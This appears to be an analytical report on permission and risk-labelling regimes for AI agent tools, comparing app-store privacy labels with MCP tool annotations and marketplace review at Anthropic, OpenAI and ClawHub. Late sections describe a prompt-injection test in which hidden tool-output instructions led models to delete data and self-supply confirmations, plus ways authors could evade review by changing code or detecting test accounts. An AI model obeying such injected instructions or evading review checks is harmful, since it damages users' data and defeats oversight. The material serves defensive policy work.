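Phones ask for permission at installation or at first use, and neither method suits agents well. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that approval at installation depends on the user knowing in advance what the software will need, whereas an agent often works this out during a task. Prompts at first use depend on there being only a few, but an agent booking a trip might need a passport number, a credit card, a calendar and a home address within a minute.

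Wu and colleagues suggest predicting the user's answers instead. They asked 205 people which data a future assistant should share in various situations, then trained a system to predict their choices. It was right 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% when it had no record of the person's earlier decisions. The scenarios were hypothetical, and because they covered only data sharing, they provide little evidence about whether a system could safely predict approval for deleting files or making payments.

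Some tools will not fit any platform's list of risk levels. Apple can rate deleting photos in advance because it has defined that action, but it could not rate every command a shell can run. A host could use platform-set levels for common actions and require approval for the rest. Tool authors would then have a reason to split general tools into specific ones, since actions with known levels would run with fewer approval prompts.

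## App-store review and developers' own declarations

The company that makes a phone's operating system usually runs its main app store too, so it can also control apps before anyone installs them. Google treats a few kinds of access as sensitive and requires developers to justify requesting them. For most other personal data, Google and Apple have developers fill in a form about what the app collects, then publish the answers as a privacy label. These labels are a close precedent for MCP annotations because in both cases the author describes their own product and benefits if users see nothing to worry about.

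### Text messages and call logs on Google Play

Android apps already needed the user's approval to read text messages. In October 2018, Google (2018) announced that its store would also limit which apps could ask for that approval. According to XDA Developers' *Google's restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions*, only the app a user had chosen as the default for calls or texts could have this access, with few exceptions. Developers who wanted to keep the access had to submit a form declaring why they needed it. In *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, Bankhead (2019) warned on behalf of Google Play that the store would remove apps that requested these permissions if their developers had not submitted the form.

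Google publishes a table of the permissions an app can request for each acceptable purpose, subject to Google's review. For instance, an app that sends text alerts in an emergency can request permission to send messages but not to read them. This leaves less to argue about than asking whether an app's request is reasonable.

The number of apps in Google's app store with access to text messages and call logs fell by 98% in 2019, according to Google figures in Engadget's *Android saw a 98 percent drop in apps*. Google said the remaining 2% needed the data for their core tasks, but it was judging apps it had itself approved. The size of the drop suggests that most developers either had little use for the data or did not think their access was worth defending.

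The rule was easy to enforce because an Android app must list the permissions it wants in a file that the store can read automatically. A developer could give a false reason for reading text messages but could not hide the request. The store also removed apps whose developers did not submit the form. MCP has no equivalent check on an author who marks `delete_file` as read-only.

### Verification of account permissions

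Google has a similar process for software that connects to people's Google accounts, which can include agent tools. A tool that reads a user's Google Drive files, for example, may need a "restricted scope", a permission that gives wide access to the user's data. Google's *Restricted scope verification* generally requires developers to pass a review before requesting a restricted scope from any user. Software that stores the data on a server or sends it through one also needs a security assessment.

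Google's *Security Assessment* describes an annual check in which an outside assessor examines whether the software can handle data securely and delete it when a user asks. Google estimates that verification for restricted scopes takes six weeks, but does not guarantee that timeline. If Google rejects the software, its access under those scopes stops working for its users, whatever the developer has declared.

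The developer pays for the assessment. In July 2020, Pan (2020) worried in a forum post, *OAuth Verification Cost*, about a charge of $15,000 to $75,000, although Google's support staff replied that Pan's request to display a logo needed only simpler verification. D'Mello (2024), in *Casa verification*, quotes a message from Google ending a free option in which developers scanned their own software. Developers would instead pay "a small cost" to an independent assessor. Temple (2026), in *CASA Assessment*, expected to pay at least $675 per app and to recover it by charging users. These are developers' reports, not official prices, but they suggest that the cost has fallen considerably.

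A $675 fee would take about three weeks' income from the tool author in the earlier example, who earned $1,000 a month. An author who gives a tool away would have to pay the fee out of pocket. The fee can also encourage developers to request less access. Another developer advised Temple to check whether a sensitive scope would be enough instead of a restricted one, since that would avoid the assessment.

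### Labels that developers fill in

Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022 with its Data safety section. Apple's label covers 32 types of data, and Google's form covers 38, in 14 categories such as location and financial information. For each type on Google's form, developers have to state whether their app collects it or shares it with other companies, and for what purposes. On both stores, developers are also responsible for declaring the data collected by any outside code they include, such as an advertising library.

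A label can omit a lot without breaking Google's rules. Google does not require developers to declare data that stays on the phone or that they process only briefly. Developers can also leave out sharing with companies that process data on their behalf, sharing of anonymised data and sharing that the user has agreed to inside the app. So an app could send personal data to another company and still be accurately labelled as sharing no data under Google's definition.

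Developers have a commercial reason to declare as little as possible. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research showing that people want an app less when its label lists sensitive data. Keeping those users is part of g, the gain from a low label in the earlier model of incentives.

### How accurate the labels are

Some researchers compare the label with the app's privacy policy, which the developer also provides. *See No Evil* (Stopper and Caltrider, 2023), a Mozilla Foundation study, did this by hand for the 20 most-installed paid and 20 most-installed free apps on Google Play. Two newer studies used language models to read far more policies. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) collected policies for 7,770 games and 1,711 other apps, then compared each distinct policy with the label of the most-downloaded app it covered. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello,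 2026) compared labels with policies for 6,051 apps, category by category.

Other researchers ran the apps and recorded what data they sent. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this with iPhone apps, which it operated automatically. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) tested popular free Android apps several times over a year and also recorded what data they read.

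| Study | Sample | Compared the label with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 iPhone apps | Behaviour of the running app | 67% broke Apple's labelling rules |
| Stopper and Caltrider | 40 Android apps | Privacy policy | 78% had discrepancies, including 40% with major ones |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | About 3,950 Android apps in the last round | Behaviour of the running app | 81% had at least one discrepancy |
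| Silva and colleagues | 3,400 games and 1,254 other Android apps, one per policy | Privacy policy | 53% of games and 61% of other apps had discrepancies |
| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 Android apps | Privacy policy | 33% of entries on collection and 31% on sharing disagreed |

Every study found frequent errors, but the percentages measure different things. A mismatch between a label and a policy doesn't show which one is wrong. Many companies write one broad policy for all their products, and Silva and colleagues found 65% of the games shared a policy with another game. When they combined the labels of all the games under each policy, the labels' coverage of the policy rose by only about nine percentage points for collection and seven for sharing. Shared policies therefore explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

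Khatun and Bello also report that over 90% of apps had at least one omission in their labels' data-collection entries. This number is less informative than it looks, because each app has 14 such entries and one misreading by the language model can create an apparent error. If the model misread 5% of entries at random, about half of all consistent apps would seem to have a mismatch. The share of individual entries that disagree is a better measure.

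In those entries, the label omitted something in the policy more often than the policy omitted something in the label. The figures were 24% and 9.5% of entries for collection, and 26% and 5% for sharing. Where a policy mentioned sharing only in general terms, the researchers assumed it covered all the data the app collected, which could exaggerate omissions from the label. They report that the gap between collection and sharing remained when they changed this assumption.

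According to Stopper and Caltrider, Snapchat's label listed no sharing of personal data with third parties, while its policy allowed sharing with outside games and other services built into the app. Google's exemption for companies that process data on the developer's behalf did not appear to apply, which makes this mismatch harder to explain.

Running the apps gives stronger evidence about what they do, but the headline figures are easy to misread. Xiao and colleagues chose apps that called relevant system functions or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies, so 67% is not an estimate for Apple's whole store. Arkalakis and colleagues counted data as collected whenever an app read it, but Google does not require developers to declare data that never leaves the phone. In their last round, 44% of apps sent out data that the label did not list as shared, which is a more useful figure.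 Google's exemptions would excuse some of these transfers, but the method also missed data that the apps had encrypted or disguised.

Silva and colleagues searched the code of several thousand games, without running it, for potential accesses to sensitive data. Labels covered 36% of these accesses, and privacy policies covered 67%. But the search also found location access in 98% of the games, so it presumably counted a lot of code that rarely or never runs.

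These error rates are far above the roughly 13% that Shi and colleagues' results imply for descriptions of MCP tools. But an app contains more code than a typical tool, and its label has dozens of entries that could be wrong. An author answering only four yes-or-no questions about one tool should find it easier to be accurate.

### Why developers get labels wrong

Outside code is one of the main causes of inaccurate declarations. *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig, 2026) surveyed 41 Android developers and analysed 172 online discussions of Google's form. In 38% of the discussions, developers were trying to work out what the libraries in their apps collected. Library makers' instructions are often unreliable. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 of their guides to filling in Apple's label, and 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. The analytics company Flurry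 collected precise locations through 76 of the apps, but its guide did not tell developers to declare location.

Arkalakis and colleagues traced 41% of collection discrepancies to the app's own code and the other 59% to outside code such as libraries. Some developers also put little effort into the form. In a survey by Khedkar and colleagues, 37% of developers did not sort their app's data into Google's categories at all, in some cases because they believed the app collected nothing.

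The form itself causes mistakes too. For *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023), Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues emailed developers whose labels looked odd or had changed, and analysed 225 of the replies. One company had declared its data correctly, but an administrator who did not understand the word "ephemerally" ticked the wrong box, so the store left the data off the label.

Some errors make an app look less safe than it is. Among developers who told Khandelwal and colleagues that they did not collect data, 41% had labels stating that they did. Some had deliberately declared everything the app might conceivably collect because they believed that Google looked only for undeclared collection. The researchers had chosen unusual labels, so 41% is probably too high for developers in general. Still, the replies show how checking only for omissions can encourage developers to overstate what they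 collect.

### What Apple and Google enforce

Apple states that it has not verified the information in its labels, according to Xiao and colleagues. When Mozilla asked Google about its checks, Google replied that developers alone are responsible for complete and accurate disclosures. It also said it requires developers to correct any inaccurate forms it finds and can take further action against apps that do not comply. Mozilla asked how many apps Google had reviewed and how many it had acted against, but Google's replies contained no numbers.

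Google checks some labels automatically. Developers in both surveys describe notices that Google had detected their apps sending data off the phone that the labels didn't list. In one notice, Google set a deadline in August 2022, after which it would reject the app's updates. In another case, Google rejected an app because its developer had not declared that the Google Maps library collected location. Khandelwal and colleagues report that most developers whose labels were wrong corrected them after a formal notice.

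These checks had little effect on the overall error rate. In March 2023, Arkalakis and colleagues found discrepancies in 3,363 apps. By June, 81 of those apps no longer had any, but 72 other apps now had them. Of the 99 Google apps that the researchers could test, 47 had discrepancies. Since Google mislabels many of its own apps, it probably should not rely on small developers to do better without help.

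### The case against store control

Giving a store more power to refuse access would avoid some of these problems but create others. Google's text-message rule affected useful apps as well as careless ones. Tasker, which automates jobs on a phone, kept its access after an appeal, when Google added automation apps to the list of exceptions. But XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions* reports that the security app Cerberus would lose a feature that used text messages to find a stolen phone without an internet connection, and that ACR Call Recorder would no longer be able to match recordings to phone numbers. A fixed list of acceptable purposes is easy to apply, but the people who write it can't anticipate every good reason for access.

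Developers also describe inconsistent decisions. One told Khandelwal and colleagues that Google repeatedly rejected a form with little or no explanation, then eventually accepted the same answers. Another said they declared data collection that did not happen, because Google would not publish the app otherwise. Reviews like these make labels less accurate, because developers who can't find out what is wrong have to guess what will pass.

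Delays and fees hurt small developers most. A large company can wait six weeks for verification and pay an assessor every year, but a volunteer might abandon the project. Google also sells a service called Checks that helps developers find errors before they submit an app. Khandelwal and colleagues warn that charging for help with the store's own rules could look like "pay-to-play". One developer they contacted had stopped updating apps because compliance took more effort than the small profit justified. Users of those apps may be left with old, insecure versions.

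An app store's owner can also write rules that suit its own products. Google's text-message rule favoured default phone and messaging apps, which on many Android phones are Google's own. This doesn't show that Google wrote the rule to help its own apps, because a messaging app needs to read messages. But a competitor with a new kind of product had to persuade Google to make an exception.

Courts and regulators have found problems with app stores' power, mainly over payments. In Epic Games v. Apple, a US federal court ruled in 2021 that Epic had not proved that Apple was an illegal monopolist. The court accepted that Apple's central app review, particularly by people, improved security. It also found that Apple's commission of up to 30% brought in profits above a competitive level, and ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. In April 2025, the European Commission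 fined Apple €500 million under the EU's Digital Markets Act for restricting how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Neither the court nor the Commission found that Apple had rated rivals' apps as riskier than its own, but both decisions are a reason to be wary of letting one company review products, take a share of their sales and compete with them.

### Which features made declarations more accurate

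No study has tested different rules on otherwise similar apps, so the evidence comes from comparing systems and tracking them over time. Requiring a label seems to have achieved little without checks. The share of Android apps with discrepancies stayed at about 81% from March to September 2023. Only 47% of the 1.1 million apps that Khandelwal and colleagues examined had a label in May 2023, ten months after Google's deadline. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) summarises a comparison of 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple introduced labels, which found no change in how the apps used data.

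Google had much more success when it could see requests for access and refuse them. The 98% drop measures how many apps gave up access, not how honest the remaining developers' reasons were. The main advantage of this approach is that it depends less on honesty, since even a developer who lies about the purpose has to request access to text messages to get it.

The most promising feature of app-store labels is a specific notice that identifies data missing from the label and sets a deadline for correcting it. Developers did respond to these notices, but Google detected too few errors for the notices to change the overall error rate. A store should also check for data that developers declare but never collect. Otherwise, it will reward developers who declare everything, which for agent tools would mean marking every action as destructive.

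Outside reviews may help, but only if the reviewer has to check the label. In the study by Arkalakis and colleagues, a few apps had passed a voluntary security review that the developer paid for. Of the reviewed apps, 16 of 34 (47%) had discrepancies in March 2023 and 9 of 27 (33%) in September, both well below the 81% for all apps. The gap can't be attributed to the review alone, because Google notes that such a review may not verify the label, and developers who pay for one are probably more careful to begin with.

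Better information from library makers would help developers who want to be accurate. Khedkar and colleagues recommend that libraries come with machine-readable descriptions of the data they collect, and that software use these to suggest entries for the label. Nobody has shown how much this would improve accuracy, and someone would have to check the descriptions, because many existing guides are wrong.

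An agent marketplace that can read a tool's code could combine these methods by checking the code for a short list of serious effects, such as deleting data or making payments, and requiring a justification only when it finds one. If a tool runs on its author's own server, the marketplace can't read the code, so the service that holds the user's data would have to require the justification, as Google does for restricted scopes.

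## Review in marketplaces for agent tools

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a marketplace of outside tools for their own agents, and both require authors to annotate every tool they submit. This deals with missing annotations, but false ones are harder to catch, especially on tools whose code the companies can't read.

### Anthropic's directory

Anthropic's directory lists connectors, which link Claude to outside services through MCP servers. According to Anthropic's checklist for authors, a submission goes through up to four stages:

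1. The author gives every tool a title and a label. Tools that only read need the read-only annotation, and tools that modify or delete data need the destructive one.
2. The author tests every tool, then submits the server with documentation and a login to a test account that contains data.
3. Anthropic scans the server automatically for compliance with its policy and, by default, lists it as a "Community" connector.
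4. Anthropic may select connectors that look highly useful for a slower review, in which reviewers test each tool. These can earn the "Verified" label.

The annotations control when Claude asks for approval. Claude can run tools marked read-only without asking before each call, but it always asks before running tools marked destructive.

Anthropic makes errors less likely by restricting what one tool may do. It rejects any tool that can both read and write, such as a general `api_request` tool, even if the description explains which uses are safe. Developers must provide separate tools for reading and writing, and Anthropic prefers separate tools for creating, updating and deleting. Each label then covers a narrower range of actions. A label can still cover different kinds of actions, because Anthropic accepts tools that run free-form queries as long as the description names the service they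 query. One such tool could fetch both a public price list and a customer's medical record, and a read-only label would be accurate for both.

In an older developer FAQ, Anthropic attributed 30% of rejections to missing annotations. A program can easily detect a missing annotation, so this figure doesn't show how many false annotations Anthropic caught. At the time, Anthropic said it had reviewed the servers in the directory, and warned that it had too many submissions to promise each developer a reply. Automatic listing presumably shortened the queue, but a connector can now appear in the directory before a person has reviewed it.

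Connectors get the deeper review based on how useful they are, not how risky they are. A connector that can wipe a customer database may never get that review if few people use it. Choosing by popularity is still defensible, since a false label on a popular tool affects more people. Anthropic's *Connector verification* says that before users connect a Community connector, Claude reminds them that nobody has reviewed it in depth.

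After that reminder, tools from Community and Verified connectors run the same way, so read-only tools from either can skip prompts. Anthropic could strengthen the distinction by having Claude ask before it first uses each read-only tool from a Community connector. This would add a few prompts, but only for tools whose read-only labels no reviewer has tested.

### OpenAI's directory

OpenAI's directory for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex lists plugins, which are packages that can contain a connection to an MCP server, skills or both. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a plugin's author verifies their own or their company's identity, uploads the package and proves control of the server's web domain. OpenAI then connects to the server and imports its tool definitions, including the annotations. Automated checks flag possible problems. The author has to fix some of these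 before submitting the plugin, while others can go to OpenAI's review team.

For a plugin with a server, the author also provides a video and eight test cases, plus a test account if users have to sign in. The plugin should complete the request in five cases and take no action in the other three. For example, one case might check that a note-taking plugin does nothing when a user asks it to transfer $100. These tests can reveal that a plugin is broken or acts too readily. But the author writes all eight, so they are unlikely to expose anything the author wants to hide.

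Authors have to set three annotations (read-only, destructive and open-world) to true or false on every tool. OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announced that the submission form would also require a written explanation of each value, to prevent avoidable rejections. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* now say these explanations are no longer required. If an automated check flags an annotation, the author can appeal and explain it. However, OpenAI's list of submission errors still includes a missing justification among the errors that block a submission, so developers may find conflicting instructions.

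Dropping the written justification has a drawback. An explanation is only another claim by the author, but writing one makes a careless author think about each value and gives OpenAI a specific statement to test. The appeal system is more efficient because reviewers spend their time on disputed labels, but an author whose false label passes the automated check never has to explain it.

OpenAI has a rule similar to Anthropic's against general-purpose tools. Authors have to list each operation as its own tool, and they can't offer unreviewed operations through a tool that runs whatever the agent selects.

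### Labels that are hard to get right

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists four common reasons for rejection: reviewers can't connect to the server, test cases fail, a tool returns personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention, and annotations don't match what the tools do. Only the last directly concerns the risk label, and it isn't always clear whether the developer or the reviewer is right about it.

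In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer with the username Hyunje_kim describes a rejection for mismatched annotations. The feedback did not identify the tool, so the developer had to guess. The most likely candidate was a tool marked read-only that starts a session on the company's own server, which the company clears regularly. Starting a session creates data, so the tool is not read-only by MCP's definition. OpenAI's current guidelines also don't allow the read-only label for tools that start jobs and keep a record of the jobs' state. The developer planned to change the label to "not read-only", which is probably correct. With that label, the user might have to approve an action that has almost no consequences for them.

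Taken literally, OpenAI's rule would cover far more tools than this one. Under its review requirements, a tool that writes logs is not read-only, and most web servers log the requests they receive. OpenAI presumably doesn't mean routine logs. A more useful test would be whether the tool changes anything that the user or another person would care about, but applying that test takes judgement, and tool authors could dispute the result.

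The open-world annotation also caused trouble. Someone, apparently from OpenAI, told Hyunje_kim that it "isn't super well-defined" and said it covers effects visible to someone other than the current user. The plugin guidelines instead define it by whether the tool deals with public or open-ended entities. OpenAI's explanations of the destructive annotation also differ slightly. The table applies them to three examples.

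| Tool | Annotation | Under the plugin guidelines | Under another OpenAI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a file to a trash folder | Destructive | Probably true, because being able to undo an action is not enough to justify "false" | Probably false, because the review requirements reserve "true" for irreversible outcomes |
| Posts a message in a company's private Slack workspace | Open-world | Can be false, because the workspace is bounded | True in the forum reply, because other people see the message |
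| Searches the web | Open-world | True | False by the forum reply's definition, because nobody else sees an effect |

Two careful developers could therefore label the same tool differently and both cite OpenAI in support. The guidelines should presumably take precedence over a forum reply, but a developer whose submission has just been rejected will probably consult both.

Marketplaces also define "destructive" differently. An email tool can be non-destructive under MCP's definition, but OpenAI treats an irreversible send as destructive. Anthropic's checklist applies the label to tools that modify or delete data, and sending an email arguably does neither. A server normally gives every host the same annotations, so a developer who wants to be listed in both directories has to satisfy the stricter definition for each tool. Users of the host with the looser definition may then see extra prompts.

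Vague feedback makes these problems worse. In the discussion under OpenAI's roundup, one developer reports that the same app has been rejected four times, with a wait of one to two weeks each time, and asks OpenAI which tool is mislabelled. Another mentions approval times of 60 to 90 days. Developers in this position may choose the most cautious value for every annotation, as some Android developers did with Google's privacy form. OpenAI's submission site now shows the issues found with individual tools, which should reduce the guesswork.

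### Changes after approval

OpenAI scans each published plugin's server every day and compares its tools with the approved definitions. In an example from its review requirements, the developer of a note-taking plugin adds a `create_note` tool, changes `search` so it can search a single folder, and deletes `archive_note`. The next scan removes `archive_note` immediately. The new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and users keep the old definition of `search` until the new one passes. The developer can appeal a finding, but automatic updates to the server's tools pause during the appeal.

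This continuous review stops an author from getting an accurate label approved and then replacing it with a false one. It is less effective against code changes, because OpenAI keeps a copy of the tool's definition but not its code. Suppose the author of a harmless `search` tool changes the code so that each search also deletes old notes. The definition would still match the approved one, so comparing definitions would not detect the change. OpenAI acknowledges that server changes take effect before a scan can find or approve them.

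Holding back new definitions can delay an honest correction. If a developer updates a tool so that it deletes notes and changes its label from read-only to destructive, the new code starts deleting notes immediately, but the read-only label stays in force until the new definition passes OpenAI's checks. OpenAI asks developers to keep their servers compatible with the live definition until then, so a careful developer would wait before adding the deletion. OpenAI could avoid relying on developers to wait by applying more cautious labels as soon as a scan finds them and holding back only less cautious ones. It already removes deleted tools without waiting for checks.

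The Anthropic Software Directory Policy provides for both initial and ongoing reviews. But Anthropic warns users that developers can change a connector's tools at any time, and advises them to watch for unexpected changes in behaviour. Users would find it hard, though, to spot a tool quietly copying data.

Skills are easier to freeze, because their text is in the package that the author uploads. At OpenAI, an author who changes a skill has to upload a new version, which goes through its own checks. But a skill can also refer the agent to a web page, which the page's owner can edit at any time. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a security company demonstrated in June 2026 that linked content can change after a skill has passed its scans.

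Anthropic's policy forbids software from directing Claude to fetch behavioural instructions from outside sources. This rule addresses the most direct way for outside instructions to reach an agent, but an agent could still follow instructions hidden in a linked page it opens for ordinary information. Banning all links would be safer but would rule out skills that depend on current documentation or prices.

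Marketplaces could repeat their tests as well as their scans. OpenAI asks developers to keep the test account and its sample data for later reviews, so its reviewers could run the same requests again and check what changed in the account. Repeated tests would catch many accidental changes, but they would be less reliable against a dishonest author, who could program the server to behave well whenever it detected the test account.

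### Open registries

The official MCP Registry leaves nearly all review to others. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, its maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They do not remove buggy servers or ones with security vulnerabilities, and they advise people who use the data to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The policy does not list a false read-only label as grounds for removal. A removed server's details usually remain available with the status "deleted", and each marketplace that copied the entry has to act on that change itself.

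ClawHub, the registry for the agent platform OpenClaw, is also open to anyone who wants to publish. Unlike the other three, it sets a risk level itself. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that each skill or plugin is rated low, medium or high risk based on how much power it has when used as intended. Each also gets a separate status, such as "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious", which indicates how users should respond. A skill that publishes posts from a user's account might have medium risk and the status "Review", even if its author has described it honestly.

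The author's declarations are only one input to this rating. ClawHub's audit software also compares the skill's name, description and requested permissions with its files, and checks whether a user would expect it to have that much access. This is better than accepting the author's label. It is also useful to separate how powerful a skill is from how suspicious it looks, but the separation is incomplete because "high" covers severe findings and signs of malice as well as powerful access. A user therefore can't tell from a "high" rating alone whether a skill is powerful but legitimate or looks malicious but has little power.

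The ratings also depend on what the software can read. A later version of the documentation adds a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, which could not inspect compiled Python files. Until Tencent fixed this, OpenClaw would reject any skill that contained such files. This is inconvenient for some authors, but it is safer than marking an uninspected file as clean.

People play a smaller part in review. Signed-in users can report misleading descriptions or undeclared permissions, and OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says moderators can hide a listing while they investigate, then restore it if they find no problem. Reporting works only if users look closely at what they install.

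### Evidence from OpenClaw's registry

Few users seem to review listings. *After the Party*, a study of the skill registry ClawHub in the first half of 2026, found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.7% had a comment. The registry grew from about 33,400 listings in March to 65,175 in June. Nearly every listing identified an owner and had a result from at least one automated check, but there was little evidence that anyone other than the publisher had read the skill.

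Among skill listings with readable text, 85% contained signs of at least one of twelve powerful abilities, including running shell commands (58%) and using a network (57%). These figures probably overstate what skills do, because the researchers searched mainly for text patterns and counted a web address as a sign of network access. They had not yet checked the method against human labels.

Three automated scanners covered 61,990 of the listings: one that used a language model, one that searched code for fixed patterns, and VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many antivirus products. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446. The scanners disagreed on the other 23,702, or 38% of the listings scanned. Some disagreement is natural, since antivirus products and language models detect different things, but a marketplace that displays a single badge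 has to decide which scanner to rely on.

To find out which scanner was right, two people with security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, a broader category than malware.

| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
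|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Fixed patterns | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The people also had concerns about an estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates apply to a pool of only 276 skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March, so they may not hold for newer skills. ClawHub's documentation also describes a somewhat different mix of scanners from the one in the study.

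Having a person review every flagged skill would be expensive but feasible. At ten minutes each, the 24,148 listings would take about 4,000 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year. Reviewing updates would take more time, and the reviewers would still miss the concerning skills that no scanner had flagged.

An in-depth review of the most popular tenth of ClawHub listings, about 6,500 skills, would cover only 47% of downloads. Anthropic's plan to select useful connectors could face the same limit if people spread their use as widely as they do on ClawHub. Reviewers who select by popularity therefore also need a rule for selecting tools with dangerous abilities, however few people use them.

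Metadata was a poor substitute for review, since none of the seven features the researchers tested, such as stars, downloads and version counts, consistently predicted whether a skill would remain listed. This is only weak evidence about risk, because over 97% of skills stayed listed and a listed skill isn't necessarily safe. But it suggests that a formula based on popularity could soon become outdated in a fast-growing registry.

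Outside researchers can check an operator's ratings only while they can see the underlying data. During the study, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible, and the site stopped showing the text of comments. Both changes may have been justified, but they make it harder for outsiders to find errors in the registry's risk levels.

### What operators gain from a listing

Marketplace operators want large catalogues because more tools make their agents more useful. OpenAI has published a guide to converting plugins made for Anthropic's Claude Code and submitting them to OpenAI's directory. Anthropic lists tools by default after an automated scan, which also favours growth. Neither policy is careless in itself, but long queues create pressure to replace human review with faster checks, and lenient checks let in more tools than strict ones.

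Reputation gives marketplace operators a stronger reason to be careful than an anonymous author has. If a listed connector deletes customers' data, people will blame the company whose directory recommended it as well as the author. But operators have more reason to prevent harm that users can see and trace than leaks that nobody connects to a particular tool. Concern for reputation may also explain why operators prefer to ban some actions outright. Anthropic refuses connectors that transfer money or other financial assets unless it has given written permission, and OpenAI bars plugins from making money transfers or investment trades.

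DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, may soon have to balance the same interests. TechNode reported in November 2026 that the company was planning an official store for its agent platform, Harness, which already had about 35,000 third-party plugins (*DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million*). Roughly 60% of active users had created or installed at least one plugin. For now, DeepSeek's website directs users looking for community plugins to a GitHub topic, a tag that developers can add to their own projects.

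DeepSeek has promised better security for plugins and support for plugin authors, including recommendations and rewards in tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use of their models. It had still not published the support programme's rules in early November, according to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (凤凰网, 2026). If the rewards depend on how much people use a plugin, its author will gain more from a low risk label. The store would also start with tens of thousands of existing plugins to check, so DeepSeek will have to choose between a long delay and a quick automated review.

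Operators may also compete with the tools they review. Under OpenAI's guidelines, plugins should offer functions that its products don't already have built in. Published plugins must keep meeting the guidelines, so one could fall out of compliance when OpenAI adds a similar feature. OpenAI also reserves the right to remove any plugin at any time, for any reason, and it chooses which ones appear on the directory's main pages. It could therefore disadvantage a competitor without misstating the risk of the competitor's tools. These rules aren't evidence that OpenAI has done this, and a directory full of duplicates would be less useful. But the rules are a reason to publish risk ratings separately from decisions about promotion, so that outsiders can compare the operator's ratings of its own tools with those of its rivals' tools.

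DeepSeek takes a more open approach and lets third-party plugins replace Harness's built-in functions. This is better for competition, but if a plugin could replace the function that handles approval requests, one wrongly rated plugin could weaken the checks on every other tool.

### Tools outside the directory

None of these operators can control every tool its users connect. Anthropic's directory is optional, and anyone who has a connector's web address can add it as a custom connector, which works the same way as a listed one. According to Anthropic's older answers for developers, only paying customers can do this. OpenAI also supports custom connections to servers for private use or within a company's workspace. An author whose tool fails review can therefore still give users its address.

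Customers can use a tool through its address even if a marketplace doesn't list it. The objections to app stores' power are therefore less serious here, since a rejected author loses visibility rather than all access to users. But removal from the marketplace is also a weaker penalty for a false label.

The bans on money transfers have a similar side effect. People who want an agent to transfer money will have to connect a payment server without help from either directory, so some of the most dangerous actions get the least review. A directory operator could instead accept a few payment tools under strict conditions, such as a low spending limit and approval for every transfer.

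Operators could also make review more valuable to authors. If a host ignored read-only labels from unlisted servers and asked the user before every call to them, an honest author would have a good reason to submit the tool for review. Users could still connect any server, but a read-only label would remove prompts only after someone other than the author had checked it.

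## The decision at run time: host application, user or AI reviewer

Even an accurate risk label protects nobody if the host runs every call without stopping. Just before an action runs, the host can let it through, ask the user or pass it to an AI reviewer. Based on the code of MCP servers and hosts, *When Neither Side Confirms* reported in November 2026 that most of them do nothing by default at this point.

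### Who asks before a destructive call

Besides the host's own approval prompt, MCP supports "elicitation", in which the server sends a question and the host displays it to the user. MCP doesn't specify what a server should do when the host can't display the question.

The researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP Registry and had language models read the tools' code. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% interval 82–95%). Another 8.9% have a step that the agent's own model can complete, for example by adding `confirm=true` to the call. Fewer than 1% accept confirmation only from a person. Two people checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the language models about the confirmation step on 58. They judged five supposedly destructive actions to be reversible or harmless, so the language models probably counted somewhat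 too many tools as destructive.

Even servers that ask the user for confirmation often don't require an answer. The researchers found 168 tools that by default use elicitation to ask the user before a destructive action. If the host can't display the question, 30 of them go ahead, 100 accept a confirmation from the model and only 38 refuse. Some server developers expect the host to ask instead. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation by default because, according to its documentation, MCP hosts already control destructive calls.

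Of the 41 popular open-source hosts in the study, 32 have no approval step for tool calls by default. These include 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 software kits for building agents. The kits' makers leave approval to the developers who use them, and 12 of the kits provide a way to add it. Seven applications, including Visual Studio Code, prompt the user before ordinary tool calls. OpenAI's Codex uses the tool's annotations to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code has a language model decide. Annotating a tool as destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41 hosts, because they either prompt regardless of the annotation or never prompt.

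The researchers also tested what happens when no one is asked to approve an action. They connected four of the kits to a test server and hid an instruction in the text returned by one of its tools, telling the model to delete an extra note. Four of five low-cost models deleted the note in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did. When deletion required a confirmation from the model, the models usually supplied it, even if the hidden instruction hadn't mentioned it. A confirmation that the model can give itself therefore doesn't reliably stop a model that an attacker has misled.

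### What would change if hosts used the labels

To see how the two sides combine, the researchers paired each of 269 destructive tools with each host. With the 25 applications, this makes 6,725 pairs, which they weighted so that the tools would represent the sampled part of the registry. For each pair, they worked through the default settings:

1. If the host prompts for the tool, a person has to approve the call.
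2. If the host doesn't prompt, the server may ask the user, either through the host or in some other way, such as on a web page.
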